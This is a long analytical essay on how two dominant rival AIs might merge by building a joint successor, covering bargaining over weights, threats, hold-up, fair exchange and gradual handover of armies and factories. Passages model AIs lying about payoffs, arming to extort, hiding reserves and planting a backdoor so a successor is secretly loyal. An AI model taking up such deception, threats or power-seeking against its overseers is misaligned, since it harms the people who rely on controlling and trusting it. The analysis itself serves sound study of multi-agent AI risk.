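If A's forecast is right, a typical century has 60 wet years and 40 dry ones, and A's weight is above 0.999 by the end. B agreed to the merger because it expected its own weight to grow instead. The participation constraint is satisfied on the day of the merger, but it does not protect a party whose beliefs turn out to be wrong.

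Critch doesn't recommend the rule, and told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things". Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, because letting the parties bet makes a deal attractive to both but later rewards whichever was better informed at the start. The parties could rule out such bets or limit how far the weights may move. Each would then expect to gain less, so a merger that barely meets the participation constraint might no longer meet it.

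The result also assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and still doesn't want to revise its own beliefs. If A suspects that B has seen evidence that A has not, A would do better to get that information from B first, perhaps in exchange for some of its weight.

In one respect, joint construction fits the theory better than most human arrangements do. Critch and Russell warn that a contract built on implicit bets helps only if the principals still uphold it after they learn who has won, and they note that principals usually continue to exist alongside their agent. In a full merger, A and B have already shut down, so the loser can't back out.

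When a commenter brought up Critch's paper in the 2019 discussion of how easily AIs might coordinate, Dai doubted that it applied to every decision procedure. Dai expected AIs that can merge to use procedures that survive merging, and suspected that updateless decision theory was already one. An agent following that theory picks the whole plan that looks best from its starting point and sticks to it, instead of revising its beliefs and choosing again at every step. Dai admitted not having thought much about the question.

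The doubt may be more about the description than the outcome. In Critch's mathematics, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected values, and the weights are fixed as long as each expected value is calculated from that party's original beliefs. The weights change only when the plan is rewritten as a series of choices by a machine that updates its beliefs. An updateless successor could keep its weights fixed and still give A nearly all the land after a run of wet years.

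Dai's other reservation, that Critch's model leaves out logical uncertainty, is harder to set aside. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things an agent could in principle work out from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Two AIs may well disagree about such things, and Critch accepts that real agents change their beliefs just by thinking.

Differences in patience cause a related difficulty. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that combining the goals of agents with different patience requires a non-Markovian reward, which depends on the history as well as the present situation. Suppose each year of delay halves the value of an outcome to A but reduces its value to B by only a tenth. A successor that gives both sides equal weight on the day of the merger should then plan to give A's goals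 much less weight than B's in year three (factors of 0.125 and 0.729). If it forgot the merger date and went back to equal weights each year, it would keep abandoning its own plan.

### Agents without a utility function

This arithmetic requires utility functions. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may lack explicit ones, which is a bigger problem for the weighted sum than for the general idea of a joint successor. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* goes further and rejects the premise that being an agent means maximizing a utility function, except in special cases such as a world with only one agent.

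Dai had answered a similar objection in 2019. An AI might not need to write its goals down as a formula if it could isolate the part of its neural network that encodes them. The parties could then build a successor to maximise a weighted average of the outputs of the two isolated parts. They would probably still have to look inside those parts to choose the weights, because the raw outputs could be on any scale. Some AIs might have goals too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. Dai expected that other AIs, nearly as intelligent but with separable goals, would outcompete them by merging.

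That last step is the weak one because it needs a population of varied AIs and enough time for competition to select among them, and two rivals that already dominate the world may never have gone through such competition. A reply to the 2023 post suggested instead that self-improving AIs will probably end up with a stable, explicit statement of their values, since it would make them harder to manipulate and easier to deal with. This is plausible for a later stage, but it leaves open what the first powerful AIs could do.

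The participation constraint can be applied without numbers. A only has to prefer a world run by the proposed successor to a world without a merger. Two AIs could bargain over a written list of principles or a division of territory and check each draft this way, much as human negotiators do. Without the weighted sum, they would have no guarantee against settling on a draft that could have been improved for both. They would also have to trust that training can give a successor the principles they wrote down.

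### Whether bargaining is the harder part

In the 2019 discussion, a commenter argued that deciding how to split the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that AIs would face it too. The commenter's examples were two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. Dai thought enforcement is usually the bigger problem, as with shirking inside large companies. Universities reward published papers because an agreement to reward work on the most important problems would be much harder to enforce.

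Dai's examples support the claim about people. But a joint successor is meant to provide the enforcement, so for two AIs able to build one, bargaining is a large part of the remaining problem. The participation constraint still leaves a wide range of divisions that both would accept. In Forethought's example, a side with a 95 percent chance of winning everything will accept any guaranteed share above about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and its rival will accept anything above about 1.6. Both sides would prefer any division in between to the contest, but each has a reason to hold out for a larger share.

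Dai suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could feed them into a formal bargaining solution. They would first have to agree on which solution to use, and each would still have a motive to exaggerate its disagreement payoff, meaning how well it would do without a deal, a problem Critch lists as unsolved. In the land example, Nash's rule gave A 64 percent when its disagreement payoff was 0.5. If A can persuade B that the figure is 0.6, A's share rises to about 69 percent.

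Threats work even better than lies in this example. If A acquires a weapon that would cut B's disagreement payoff from 0.2 to 0, Nash's rule gives A about 71 percent, even if A never fires it. A party that expects to bargain therefore has a reason to arm first. Some participants in these discussions consider the line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem. Others reply that the AIs could estimate how an arms race would go and write the result into the weights without running it. They would avoid building the weapons, but the party better at making threats would still get more, and the two would have to agree on a forecast that each has a reason to bias.

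Forethought calculates that both powers would accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent, and that the expected surplus from a deal shrinks as the powers learn which of them is ahead. Two parties therefore have the most to gain from settling the weights while they are still unsure who would win, even if either might try to renegotiate them after building has begun.

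## Hold-up while the successor is being built

A and B may have to bargain again even after settling every detail of the successor's goals, because they make the agreement before they build it. Some of the resources each party puts into the building have no use outside this deal. Once A has committed those resources, B can threaten to stop work unless A accepts a smaller share. Economists call this hold-up. If A expects this, it won't start building, even though both parties would gain from the finished successor.

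### Hold-up between firms

Economists studied hold-up to explain why some firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to that amount, and accepting will still be the owner's best option. If there were no other customer nearby, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 a day the press could earn elsewhere.

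The press owner has leverage too. A newspaper can't wait while it finds another press, so the owner can invent breakdowns and demand a higher rent. Klein and colleagues think this helps explain why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers can wait longer and use a press anywhere in the country, and they generally don't own one.

Their best-known case is the car-body maker Fisher Body. In 1919 it signed a ten-year contract with General Motors that required Fisher to invest in specialised production capacity. To protect Fisher, General Motors agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from the company. Fisher could then have overcharged, so the contract also set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand then rose sharply, General Motors came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest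 of Fisher in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had held up General Motors, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as proof of it.

Oliver Williamson, who did much to develop this line of thought, also saw merger as a cure. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* describes his view that an employee is less likely to hold up an employer than an independent contractor is. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) objected that a supplier who becomes an employee is just as self-interested as before. They argued that a merger changes who has residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Because the owner can charge for agreeing, the owner has more reason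 to invest beforehand and the other side has less. Hart and Moore extended this theory to employees and partnerships in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

These theories assume that even courts can't enforce some things. *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* (Kultti, 2005), written for students, presents a model in which investments are "observable but not verifiable", meaning that both firms can see them but neither can prove them to a judge. A and B have no judge, so every term of their agreement has this weakness. They also can't solve hold-up by merging, as General Motors and Fisher did, because the danger arises before their merger takes effect.

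### What the parties might sink into the build

Information is the investment that writers on AI have discussed most directly. *Agenda*, an essay about trading with partially misaligned AIs, considers an AI that must reveal its plans and abilities to get a fair deal from its developers. The developers may have to reveal their security measures in return. Either side could then back out and use what it had learned.

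The same difficulty arises between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes the months before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan might have got better terms by explaining how it planned to fight, but doing so could have ruined the plan.

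A and B might also sink physical resources into the successor. For example, A could retool a chip plant to make hardware that runs only the successor. None of these economists wrote about AI, so this is an inference from cases such as the dies that stamp body parts for one model of car. Klein and colleagues note that Ford's dies have little value to anyone but Ford, so if an independent firm owned them, Ford could force down the price it paid.

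Finally, A might have to lower its defences, for example by letting B's instruments into its factories and networks. This is also an inference, drawn from Fearon's work on concessions that make a rival stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies that work to states racing to build superintelligence, not to two AIs trying to merge.

### A worked example

Suppose the finished successor is worth 100 more to A and B together than having no deal. A must first invest 60 in a chip plant that is useless for anything else, so the project's net gain is 40. They agree that A will receive 80 and B will receive 20, which leaves each 20 ahead.

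Once A has built the plant, B demands new terms. A has already spent its 60 whether or not they finish the successor, so that 60 no longer affects what either side would accept. Neither gets anything more unless they reach a deal, which would give them 100 to divide, and two equally good bargainers would split it evenly. A receives 50 and loses 10 overall, while B receives 50 instead of 20.

A can foresee this, so it never builds the plant, and both parties lose the 20 they would have gained. B would be better off if it could bind itself not to reopen the terms. The deal can collapse even if B is no stronger than A and doesn't deceive it.

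The outcome depends on how much of its investment A could recover by putting the plant to another use. A gets that amount if the talks fail, and the parties split whatever the successor is worth beyond it.

| A could recover | A's share after B reopens the terms | A's overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −10 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 10 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 |

A starts building only if it could recover at least 20 or bargain well enough to keep 60 of the 100. It therefore has a reason to use ordinary chips for the successor, even if specialised ones would work much better. Klein and colleagues expect firms to react similarly, by investing less in specialised equipment and paying for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. Hold-up can therefore make the successor worse even when the merger goes ahead.

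### When the building shifts the balance of power

Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in standard hold-up theory, investing doesn't affect who gets to divide the gains. A's chip plant, for example, doesn't make B any better at fighting. But revealing code or opening defences does affect who divides the gains, because it changes who would win a war.

Fearon showed how such shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. A state that expects to become weaker may attack now because its rival can't commit to not exploiting its future strength. A concession can also make the rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The two countries went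 to war. An AI asked to open its networks to a rival's inspectors would face a similar choice.

Powell's model lets us calculate how large a shift in power a deal can survive. Suppose everything A and B own is worth 1, a war would destroy 20 percent of it, and each side has a 0.5 chance of winning the rest. A would then get 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, on average by fighting now.

Suppose that opening A's defences would raise B's chance of winning to 0.8. B could then get 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, by fighting, so it can insist on at least that much, which leaves A with at most 0.36. A would get more by fighting at once, so it refuses to open its defences, even though an even split without a war would have given each of them 0.5.

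If *p* is B's chance of winning after A opens up, A can keep at most 1 − 0.8*p*. This is at least 0.4 only if *p* is at most 0.75. In general, the shift in B's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the property that would survive a war, must not exceed the fraction that the war would destroy. Here the largest allowable shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

| Share of the property that war destroys | Highest chance B can reach, starting from 50% |
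|---|---|
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 93% |
| One third or more | 100% |

The more destructive a war would be, the more the parties save by avoiding it, and the more A can afford to expose itself.

These limits are generous because they assume that A keeps everything the parties save by not fighting. If A and B split the saving evenly, A gets 0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1, and the limit in the main example falls from 75 to 62.5 percent. If B can keep the whole saving, A can't accept any shift.

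B could compensate A before A opens its defences, but the stronger side could later take back any compensation still within its reach, as in Dai's war example. In Powell's model, early compensation makes almost no difference to parties that care mainly about the long run.

Powell shows that the advantage of striking first works in much the same way, because a party that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack. With the same figures, if a surprise attack gives the attacker a better than 62.5 percent chance of winning, every division of the property leaves at least one side wanting to attack. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A shared building site might create this kind of advantage if it puts each party's machines within easy reach of the other's.

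### Giving up power to match

If A's openness would make B stronger, B could weaken itself to compensate. Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) proves that in a simple two-period model, shifts in power never cause war if the parties can bargain over weapons and other sources of power as well as over the prize. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 eased tensions over the rapid growth of the American fleet. The settlement involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

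In the main example, B would have to disarm only enough to lower its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75. It could also open its own defences at the same time, which might keep both sides near 0.5. This remedy is especially useful to parties without a court because, once B has destroyed its weapons, its weakness protects A, and A no longer needs to rely on B's promise.

Chadefaux also describes how the remedy can fail. Some sources of power come in large steps, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, so a party may be unable to give up just the right amount. The parties may also differ in patience, and if the side growing stronger cares little about the future, it may refuse to make the large immediate concessions that would reassure its rival.

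B also can't hand back what it has learned from A's code. Chadefaux thinks this usually isn't a serious problem for states, because a state also needs soldiers and equipment to win a war, and it can reduce those. Such reductions may be less of a safeguard between two AIs. If A's code reveals a flaw that lets B seize A's machines, B may need hardly any weapons. A would also have to verify that B had disarmed and had no hidden reserves.

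### Which remedies for hold-up work without a court

Sharing the costs in advance solves the hold-up problem in the chip-plant example, at least in theory. If B pays A 30 before A builds the plant, each party has sunk 30. A reopened deal then gives each of them 50, so each still gains 20. The parties don't need a court to enforce the original division, because reopening it no longer hurts A.

The parties still have to make sure that both contribute. If B pays first, A can keep the money and not build. If A builds first, B can refuse to pay. They could take turns making small contributions, so that neither ever has much at risk. This is harder with disclosures, since A can't pay for half of B's secrets the way B can pay for half a chip plant. Each would have to reveal something about as dangerous as what the other reveals.

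An option contract also protects the party that invests. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, study a contract that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. They show that such a contract is enough for efficient investment and trade if courts can verify delivery. In the example, the contract could let A deliver the plant's chips in return for 80 of the successor's value. If B tried to renegotiate, A could deliver and collect the 80. But nobody can make B honour the contract, so B could take delivery and then offer 50.

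There is some evidence that option contracts work better among people than standard theory predicts. *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, by Hoppe and Schmitz, reports a laboratory experiment with 490 participants in which one side's investment directly benefited the other. Standard theory predicts that a contract is useless in this setting if the parties can renegotiate it, yet option contracts significantly increased investment compared with no contract. One possible reason is that people treat the original terms as a standard of fairness and resent attempts to change them. Two AIs might not share this attitude, and the experiment's rules enforced the contracts, which would otherwise require a court.

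Giving A ownership of the unfinished successor would strengthen A's fallback. Suppose A could complete a less useful version alone, worth 40 to it. If B reopened the terms, A would receive that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70, enough to cover its investment of 60. But B would have less reason to invest, since A could now demand better terms after B had invested.

Ownership between AIs would also rest on force. Grossman and Hart define an owner's rights as excluding anything that someone else has "taken by force". This exception matters little for most firms, but it would be central for A and B. A would own the successor only in the sense that it could keep B from taking it, for instance by defending the territory around the building site. B would then have to worry that A might tamper with the successor or keep it. A site that protects A against hold-up is therefore a poor site for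 joint construction, because both parties have to be able to trust what they see there.

Firms often rely on reputation instead. A supplier behaves well because a cheated customer won't come back, and Klein and colleagues calculate that this works if the future business is worth more than the gain from cheating. They add that reputation fails if both sides know when their last deal will be. Each will cheat in the last deal, so neither has a reason to behave well in the one before, and so on back to the start. A full merger is meant to be the last deal A and B ever make. To prevent this problem, Klein and colleagues suggest a lasting third party, such as an escrow agent or a government, or a valuable brand name that a firm could sell if it didn't cheat, but two dominant AIs about to shut down would have neither.

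Hostages depend less on outsiders, because the holder needs only physical control of the hostage, not a court. In a 1983 paper, Williamson discussed how a buyer can make an order credible by giving the seller something that the buyer will lose if it cancels. In the chip-plant example, B gains 30 by reopening the terms. A could therefore ask for control of something worth more than 30 to B, such as some of B's solar farms, and give it back when they finish the successor.

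A might keep the hostage or use it to hold B up. Klein and colleagues describe a related case. Tastee-Freeze required its franchisees to buy most of the equipment for making soft ice cream, but only rented them the patented feeder, for $1 a month. A franchisee who lost the contract would be left with equipment that was hard to resell, which gave franchisees a strong reason to maintain quality. But the company could then exploit their dependence on it.

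If a hostage is valuable to B but useless to A, A isn't tempted to keep it, but A could still threaten to destroy it unless B made concessions. If each party holds a hostage from the other, either can answer such a threat with its own. They still have to return the hostages before they merge or leave them for the successor to deal with. If they return them, whichever party gets its property back first is free to cheat.

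### Why a better contract is not enough

Economists disagree about whether missing contract terms should cause hold-up. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that firms don't need to describe every future situation in advance, as long as they can foresee what those situations might be worth to them. They can write a contract that requires both sides to report the relevant facts later and gives each a reason to tell the truth. For example, if A accuses B of understating the value of A's work, the contract can require B to respond to an offer it would accept only if it had lied. B then pays a fine if it lied, and A pays one if the accusation was false. Kultti's notes make a similar point about renegotiation. The parties can foresee its outcome, so if they could rule out renegotiating, they could write that outcome into the original contract.

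This argument may fit AIs better than people in that AIs might be much better at foreseeing what each possible design would be worth. But someone still has to collect the fines and stop the parties from agreeing to cancel the contract when its penalties become inconvenient. Without such an enforcer, A and B could have no reason to obey even a perfectly detailed contract. The argument therefore weakens the claim that hold-up comes from incomplete contracts, but it doesn't solve hold-up for parties without courts.

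An AI could also try to change itself so that it always refused to renegotiate a deal. If B believed that A would rather abandon the successor than accept less than 80, B would gain nothing by demanding new terms. But B would need to know what program A was running, and joint construction is meant for cases where B can't know this.

Each of these solutions leads to the same regress. The successor is meant to enforce agreements between A and B, but they need an enforceable agreement to build it. A and B might avoid this by first building a small enforcer whose only task is to hold them both to the terms of the larger project. If each had to contribute only 10, the risk of hold-up at that stage would deter neither, since even a reopened deal would give each about 50. But like any treaty enforcer, it would need enough weapons to compel either party, and handing those over would require as much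 trust as the merger itself.

The parties might do better to invest so little in construction that hold-up isn't a serious concern. The successor could begin as a program on ordinary computers and receive its factories and weapons only at the handover, so neither party would have to invest much beforehand. Shifts in power are harder to avoid this way. B can't check a successor built in A's territory, or A's claims about what A owns, unless A allows an inspection, and what B learns may help it win a war. The parties would have to reveal their secrets at a similar pace and compare the value of very different secrets, while each could still attack.

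## Defection when resources are handed over

Even after A and B have kept to their terms and built a successor that both trust, each still has to give it all its resources, and whichever goes first may find that the other has kept its army. In the 2009 discussion of joint construction, a commenter argued that neither side should depart from its own interests unless the two transfers would happen either together or not at all, and saw no way to arrange that.

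Dai replied that the transfers don't have to be simultaneous if the successor follows the same rule as in the construction game. Under that rule, it acts exactly as A would if only A has transferred, and starts the joint plan only once it has both sides' resources. If A transfers first and B doesn't, B faces an opponent with A's goals and strength, just as it did before. If B transfers too, it gets its share of the merger, which it must prefer or it wouldn't have agreed.

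### What the conditional successor has to be able to do

A risks nothing only if the successor can tell whether B has transferred all its resources. The successor can see that it now controls a factory that used to be B's, but not whether B has others. The commenter pointed out that the parties would also have to trust everyone who owes allegiance to either of them. If a subordinate AI or a human ally keeps taking B's orders after the handover, B has kept a resource.

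The successor also has to act exactly as A would, which requires A's knowledge and skill as well as its goals. Even a perfect imitation would be in a weaker position than A, because B helped write its program. Suppose A would give up a third of its land rather than fight. A could keep that figure secret, but B could read it in the successor's code, stay out of the merger and demand a third. A could wait until its own transfer to load such secrets into the successor, but B would then be joining a successor it hadn't fully checked.

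A's resources must also stay usable while they change hands. Suppose each side has 100 units of military and industrial strength, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the units in action. With the earlier figures for war damage and an even split, B prefers a surprise attack only if its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent. That happens if more than 40 of A's units are out of action at once, since B's 100 units would then be more than 62.5 percent of those still in action. A can stay well below this limit by transferring its resources in small batches.

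### Fair exchange without a third party

Cryptographers call the order-of-transfer problem fair exchange. Two parties each hold an electronic item, such as a signature on a contract, and want a procedure that gives both what they expected or gives neither anything. In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw survey several proofs that no such procedure exists unless the parties trust someone.

Even and Yacobi gave an early version of the argument in 1980, and Rabin reached a similar one independently. If A and B send each other messages until each can produce the other's signature, some message has to be the first that lets either of them do so. If that message goes to A, A has B's signature before B has A's, and A can stop replying. Adding more messages doesn't help, because one of them will still be the first to complete a signature.

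In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner found that fair exchange is impossible in networks with no limit on how long a message can take, even if parties might crash but never cheat. If A is waiting for B, it can't tell whether the network is slow or B has stopped for good, so it never knows when to give up. Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that neither result implies the other.

A conditional successor faces this second difficulty when it has to decide whether B has failed to transfer its resources. A mistake need not do much harm, because the successor can act for A while it waits and switch to the joint plan when B's resources arrive, provided it hasn't started a war in the meantime.

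Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved a related limit for two parties that toss a coin by exchanging messages. At every stage, each party has a fallback result that it would settle on if the other went silent. The two fallback results start out unrelated and end up the same, so the messages must change them. A cheating party can work out its own fallback result before sending its next message, and quit if it dislikes the result. If honest parties always end up agreeing, at least one side can shift the odds by at least 0.5/(4*r* + 1), where *r* is the number of rounds. That minimum is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

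Cleve's proof assumes that the honest party must settle on a result even if the other side quits. A cheat would gain nothing by quitting if that meant losing the toss, but A and B have nobody to enforce that rule before the handover. This is another reason to leave any coin toss to the successor.

Dai considered a similar problem in 2009, in which two separate programs each had to learn whether the other would cooperate. One party could arrange for its own program to miss a confirmation that the other's program received. The other's program would then cooperate, while the cheat's program would mistake it for a defector and defect. Dai's remedy was a long exchange of random ones and zeros, so that a cheat would have to guess which message was decisive. Lengthening the exchange makes a correct guess less likely but can't rule it out. Dai thought that a joint successor would avoid this problem.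 It does avoid this version, because only one machine has to decide whether the deal goes ahead.

### Using the successor as the third party

The impossibility results apply to parties that trust nobody else involved. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange with possibly malicious participants requires an identified participant whom everyone trusts beforehand, and that even this isn't enough without a further assumption. A and B have no such participant when they begin, but a successor they have built and verified together could become one. The results therefore don't rule out a safe handover, but the parties have to finish verifying the successor first.

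When two parties have a trusted mediator, they usually both send it their items. It passes them on if both arrive and otherwise abandons the exchange. A joint successor has an easier job because it keeps both items. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes a small-scale precedent, in which a secure component in a user's device can act as a third party "by proxy" because the third party's wishes are built into its operation. The successor would instead have an agreement between A and B built into it, and would not act for any outsider.

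According to *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024), protocols that use a third party assume that the third party is trustworthy, wants only to complete the exchange, and has enough leverage to make both sides comply. The successor starts with no leverage because it owns nothing. It can hold A's resources and act for A, but it can't make B hand over its own.

The successor also has a stake in the transfer. If it maximises a weighted sum of both parties' goals and already holds A's army, it might do best by seizing B's resources instead of waiting for B to hand them over. The parties would have to keep its joint goals switched off until both had transferred their resources.

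Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner's *Fair Exchange* describes how a third party can repair a failed exchange by producing the missing item, revoking the item the cheat received, or compensating the victim. The successor can't produce B's factories. It can act only for A, which is a kind of revocation because it denies B any benefit from A's transfer. If B hands over most of what it owes and keeps the rest, the successor can also compensate A by giving A's goals more weight.

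Pagnia and colleagues also discuss checking that each item matches its description, a step they consider important but often neglected. For a widely used program, the mediator can compute a digital fingerprint and compare it with a published one. But B owes the successor everything it owns, and only B can write a complete list of what it owns. The successor can confirm that B has delivered every item on a list, but this doesn't show whether the list is complete.

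Another approach is to make assets worthless to whoever holds them back. In an example from Torabi Dashti and Mauw, a taxi passenger tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the driver half. The driver has to finish the trip to get the other half, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping it. A and B could lock their factories with codes split between them, so that the factories would run again only when both delivered their shares to the successor. But the first to lock its factories would be defenceless until the other did the same, and a spiteful party could leave everything locked, just as a spiteful passenger could throw away the second half of the note.

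### Transferring a little at a time

Cryptographers often approximate a simultaneous exchange by splitting it into small pieces. In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, by Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), the parties reveal secret keys one bit at a time. If one party quits late in the exchange, just after receiving a bit, the other needs about twice as much computing to work out the rest of the key. This protects the other party only if the two have similar computing power. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* presents a method that stays fair even between parties with vastly different computing power.

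Part of an army is useful on its own, unlike part of a signature. *AI 2027* uses this to argue that its two rival powers can safely transfer their infrastructure from their current AIs to the successor a little at a time. A side that defects when the transfer is 30 percent complete has to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure, plus the 30 percent of its own that the successor already runs.

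If A and B each start with 100 units and hand 30 to the successor, B has 70 left when it defects. A's remaining 70 and the successor's 60 oppose it, so B is outnumbered 130 to 70, and its chance of winning has fallen from 50 to 35 percent. Once each side has handed over half, B would have 50 against 150. Defection is most tempting at the beginning, when it only leaves the parties where they were without a merger.

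The result depends on who has transferred what, and on whose side the successor is.

| Situation when B defects | Units on B's side | Units against B |
|---|---|---|
| Both have transferred 30, and the successor is honest | 70 | 130 |
| Only A has transferred 30, and the successor acts for A | 100 | 100 |
| Only A has transferred 30, and the successor can't fight yet | 100 | 70 |
| Both have transferred 30, and B has another 40 hidden | 110 | 130 |
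| Both have transferred 30, and the successor is secretly loyal to B | 130 | 70 |

When only A has handed over resources, a conditional successor keeps the sides even. But A can no longer back out safely, because a successor that treated A as the defector would leave A with 70 units against 130. B could stall until A gave up and then accuse A of breaking the agreement. The successor would have to decide who had defected, and each party would have a reason to fake the evidence. A detailed schedule of small matching steps would make it easier to tell who had defected.

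A hidden reserve is most useful early on. With 40 extra units, B would have 140 against 100 before the handover begins. The sides are level at 120 each when the replacement is 20 percent complete, and by the end B has 40 against 200. If B wants to use its reserve in a war, it should attack before the transfers start. It might do even better by revealing the reserve during bargaining and asking for more weight in the successor's goals.

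If the successor is secretly loyal to B, perhaps because of a backdoor, B should wait until the handover is complete before defecting. B and the successor together control 130 units against A's 70 when the handover is 30 percent complete, and all 200 at the end. Until then, A would see an orderly handover and have no warning. Transferring resources gradually protects A against open defection by B, but not against a disloyal successor that behaves well until it controls everything.

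These calculations also assume that a party's strength is the sum of its resources. If B's last 10 units include a weapon that could destroy the other 190, B remains dangerous until the final step. The parties would want to transfer such weapons early, but the successor would then receive them before it had much of a track record.

### Contributions that nobody can take back

When someone in the 2009 discussion suggested a visible, gradual transfer, the original commenter doubted it would help. If the parties can transfer each portion without risk, they could just as safely transfer everything at once. If they can't, each still risks losing something.

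Economists have studied similar situations, in which partners contribute to a project step by step without enforceable contracts. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns contributing and cannot recover what they have put in. Some projects remain unfinished even though finishing them would benefit the partners as a whole. Most of this inefficiency disappears in their "subscription game", where the partners pledge contributions and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. Dai's conditional successor is meant to make the handover work much like a subscription, since A's resources keep serving A unless B transfers too.

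Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A player can therefore punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. This threat works only while there is further cooperation to refuse, so the players can't jump straight to full cooperation. They raise their levels gradually and, when payoffs change smoothly, stay below the efficient level however patient they are. In a handover that worked this way, A and B would each permanently keep some of their resources.

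The last step is the main difficulty, because once A has transferred its final unit, it has nothing left to withhold if B keeps its own. Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, changes the usual model by letting a partner promise to make the final contribution once that contribution would complete the project. Samejima finds that this promise benefits the partner who makes it, so if A could commit this way and B couldn't, A might get better terms.

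Contributing in stages can still help. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) connect gradual investment with staged procurement, in which a buyer can end the arrangement after any stage, for example because the seller's work was poor. The prospect of further stages gives the seller a reason to do good work without a detailed contract. A and B could likewise stop after any batch that one of them failed to match, and smaller batches would limit the other's loss. However, the threat of stopping gives each a reason to behave well only while more batches remain.

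An honest successor can withhold future cooperation from a defector and also use everything A and B have already transferred against it. When B has one unit left and the successor has 199, B has no reason to fight over the last unit, so the last-step problem largely disappears. The economic models fit best when the successor can't yet use what it has received, or when the parties don't trust it to do so.

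The commenter also mentioned assets that can't be divided, such as privileges and obligations that involve outsiders. Suppose that A and B have each transferred 30 units, and that A's next asset is a defence network worth 40. Transferring it whole doesn't change the strength B faces, because the network can be used against B whether A or the successor controls it. But if the network is out of action during the transfer, B faces 90 units instead of 130, and its chance of winning rises from 35 to about 44 percent until the network is running again. The parties would need to keep such an asset running throughout the transfer, or have B switch off something of equal strength at the same time.

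### Why software is hard to hand over

A loses a factory when it hands it over, but it can give the successor its software and keep a copy. Pagnia and colleagues point out that nobody can stop the recipient of a digital item from keeping a private copy when they return it. Witnesses who watch a party delete its software also can't tell whether it kept another copy. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show only that its owner deleted one copy.

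Quantum physics offers an exception, because quantum states can't in general be copied and measuring them disturbs them. Broadbent and Islam used this in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) to design an encryption method in which the recipient can prove that it has given up any chance of reading a message, even if it later learns the key. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) describes a similar method for programs, which lets an owner verify that a borrower has returned a program and can no longer run it. The method works only for a narrow class of programs, those that check whether the result of a computation matches a target.

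These methods would not let A prove that it had deleted itself. They work because the recipient gets the data in quantum form and never has an ordinary copy, whereas A has been running an ordinary copy of its own software all along. The method in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets someone with only an ordinary computer upload encrypted data to a quantum server and later get proof that the server has erased it. But the method cannot enforce the erasure of encrypted data in ordinary form, because a dishonest server can always copy such data undetected.

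A verifier can confirm something more modest, that one particular device has wiped its working memory. In a protocol that Perito and Tsudik introduced in 2010, the verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device has to compute a short code from all the data, using the last bits to arrive as the key. It can't start until it has the key, so it has to store everything, which leaves no room for the old contents.

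The device could cheat by getting another machine to do the work, so most designers of such protocols assumed that the device was completely cut off, for example inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that any helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. The verifier requests randomly chosen pieces of the stored data and times the replies, so a distant helper would answer too late.

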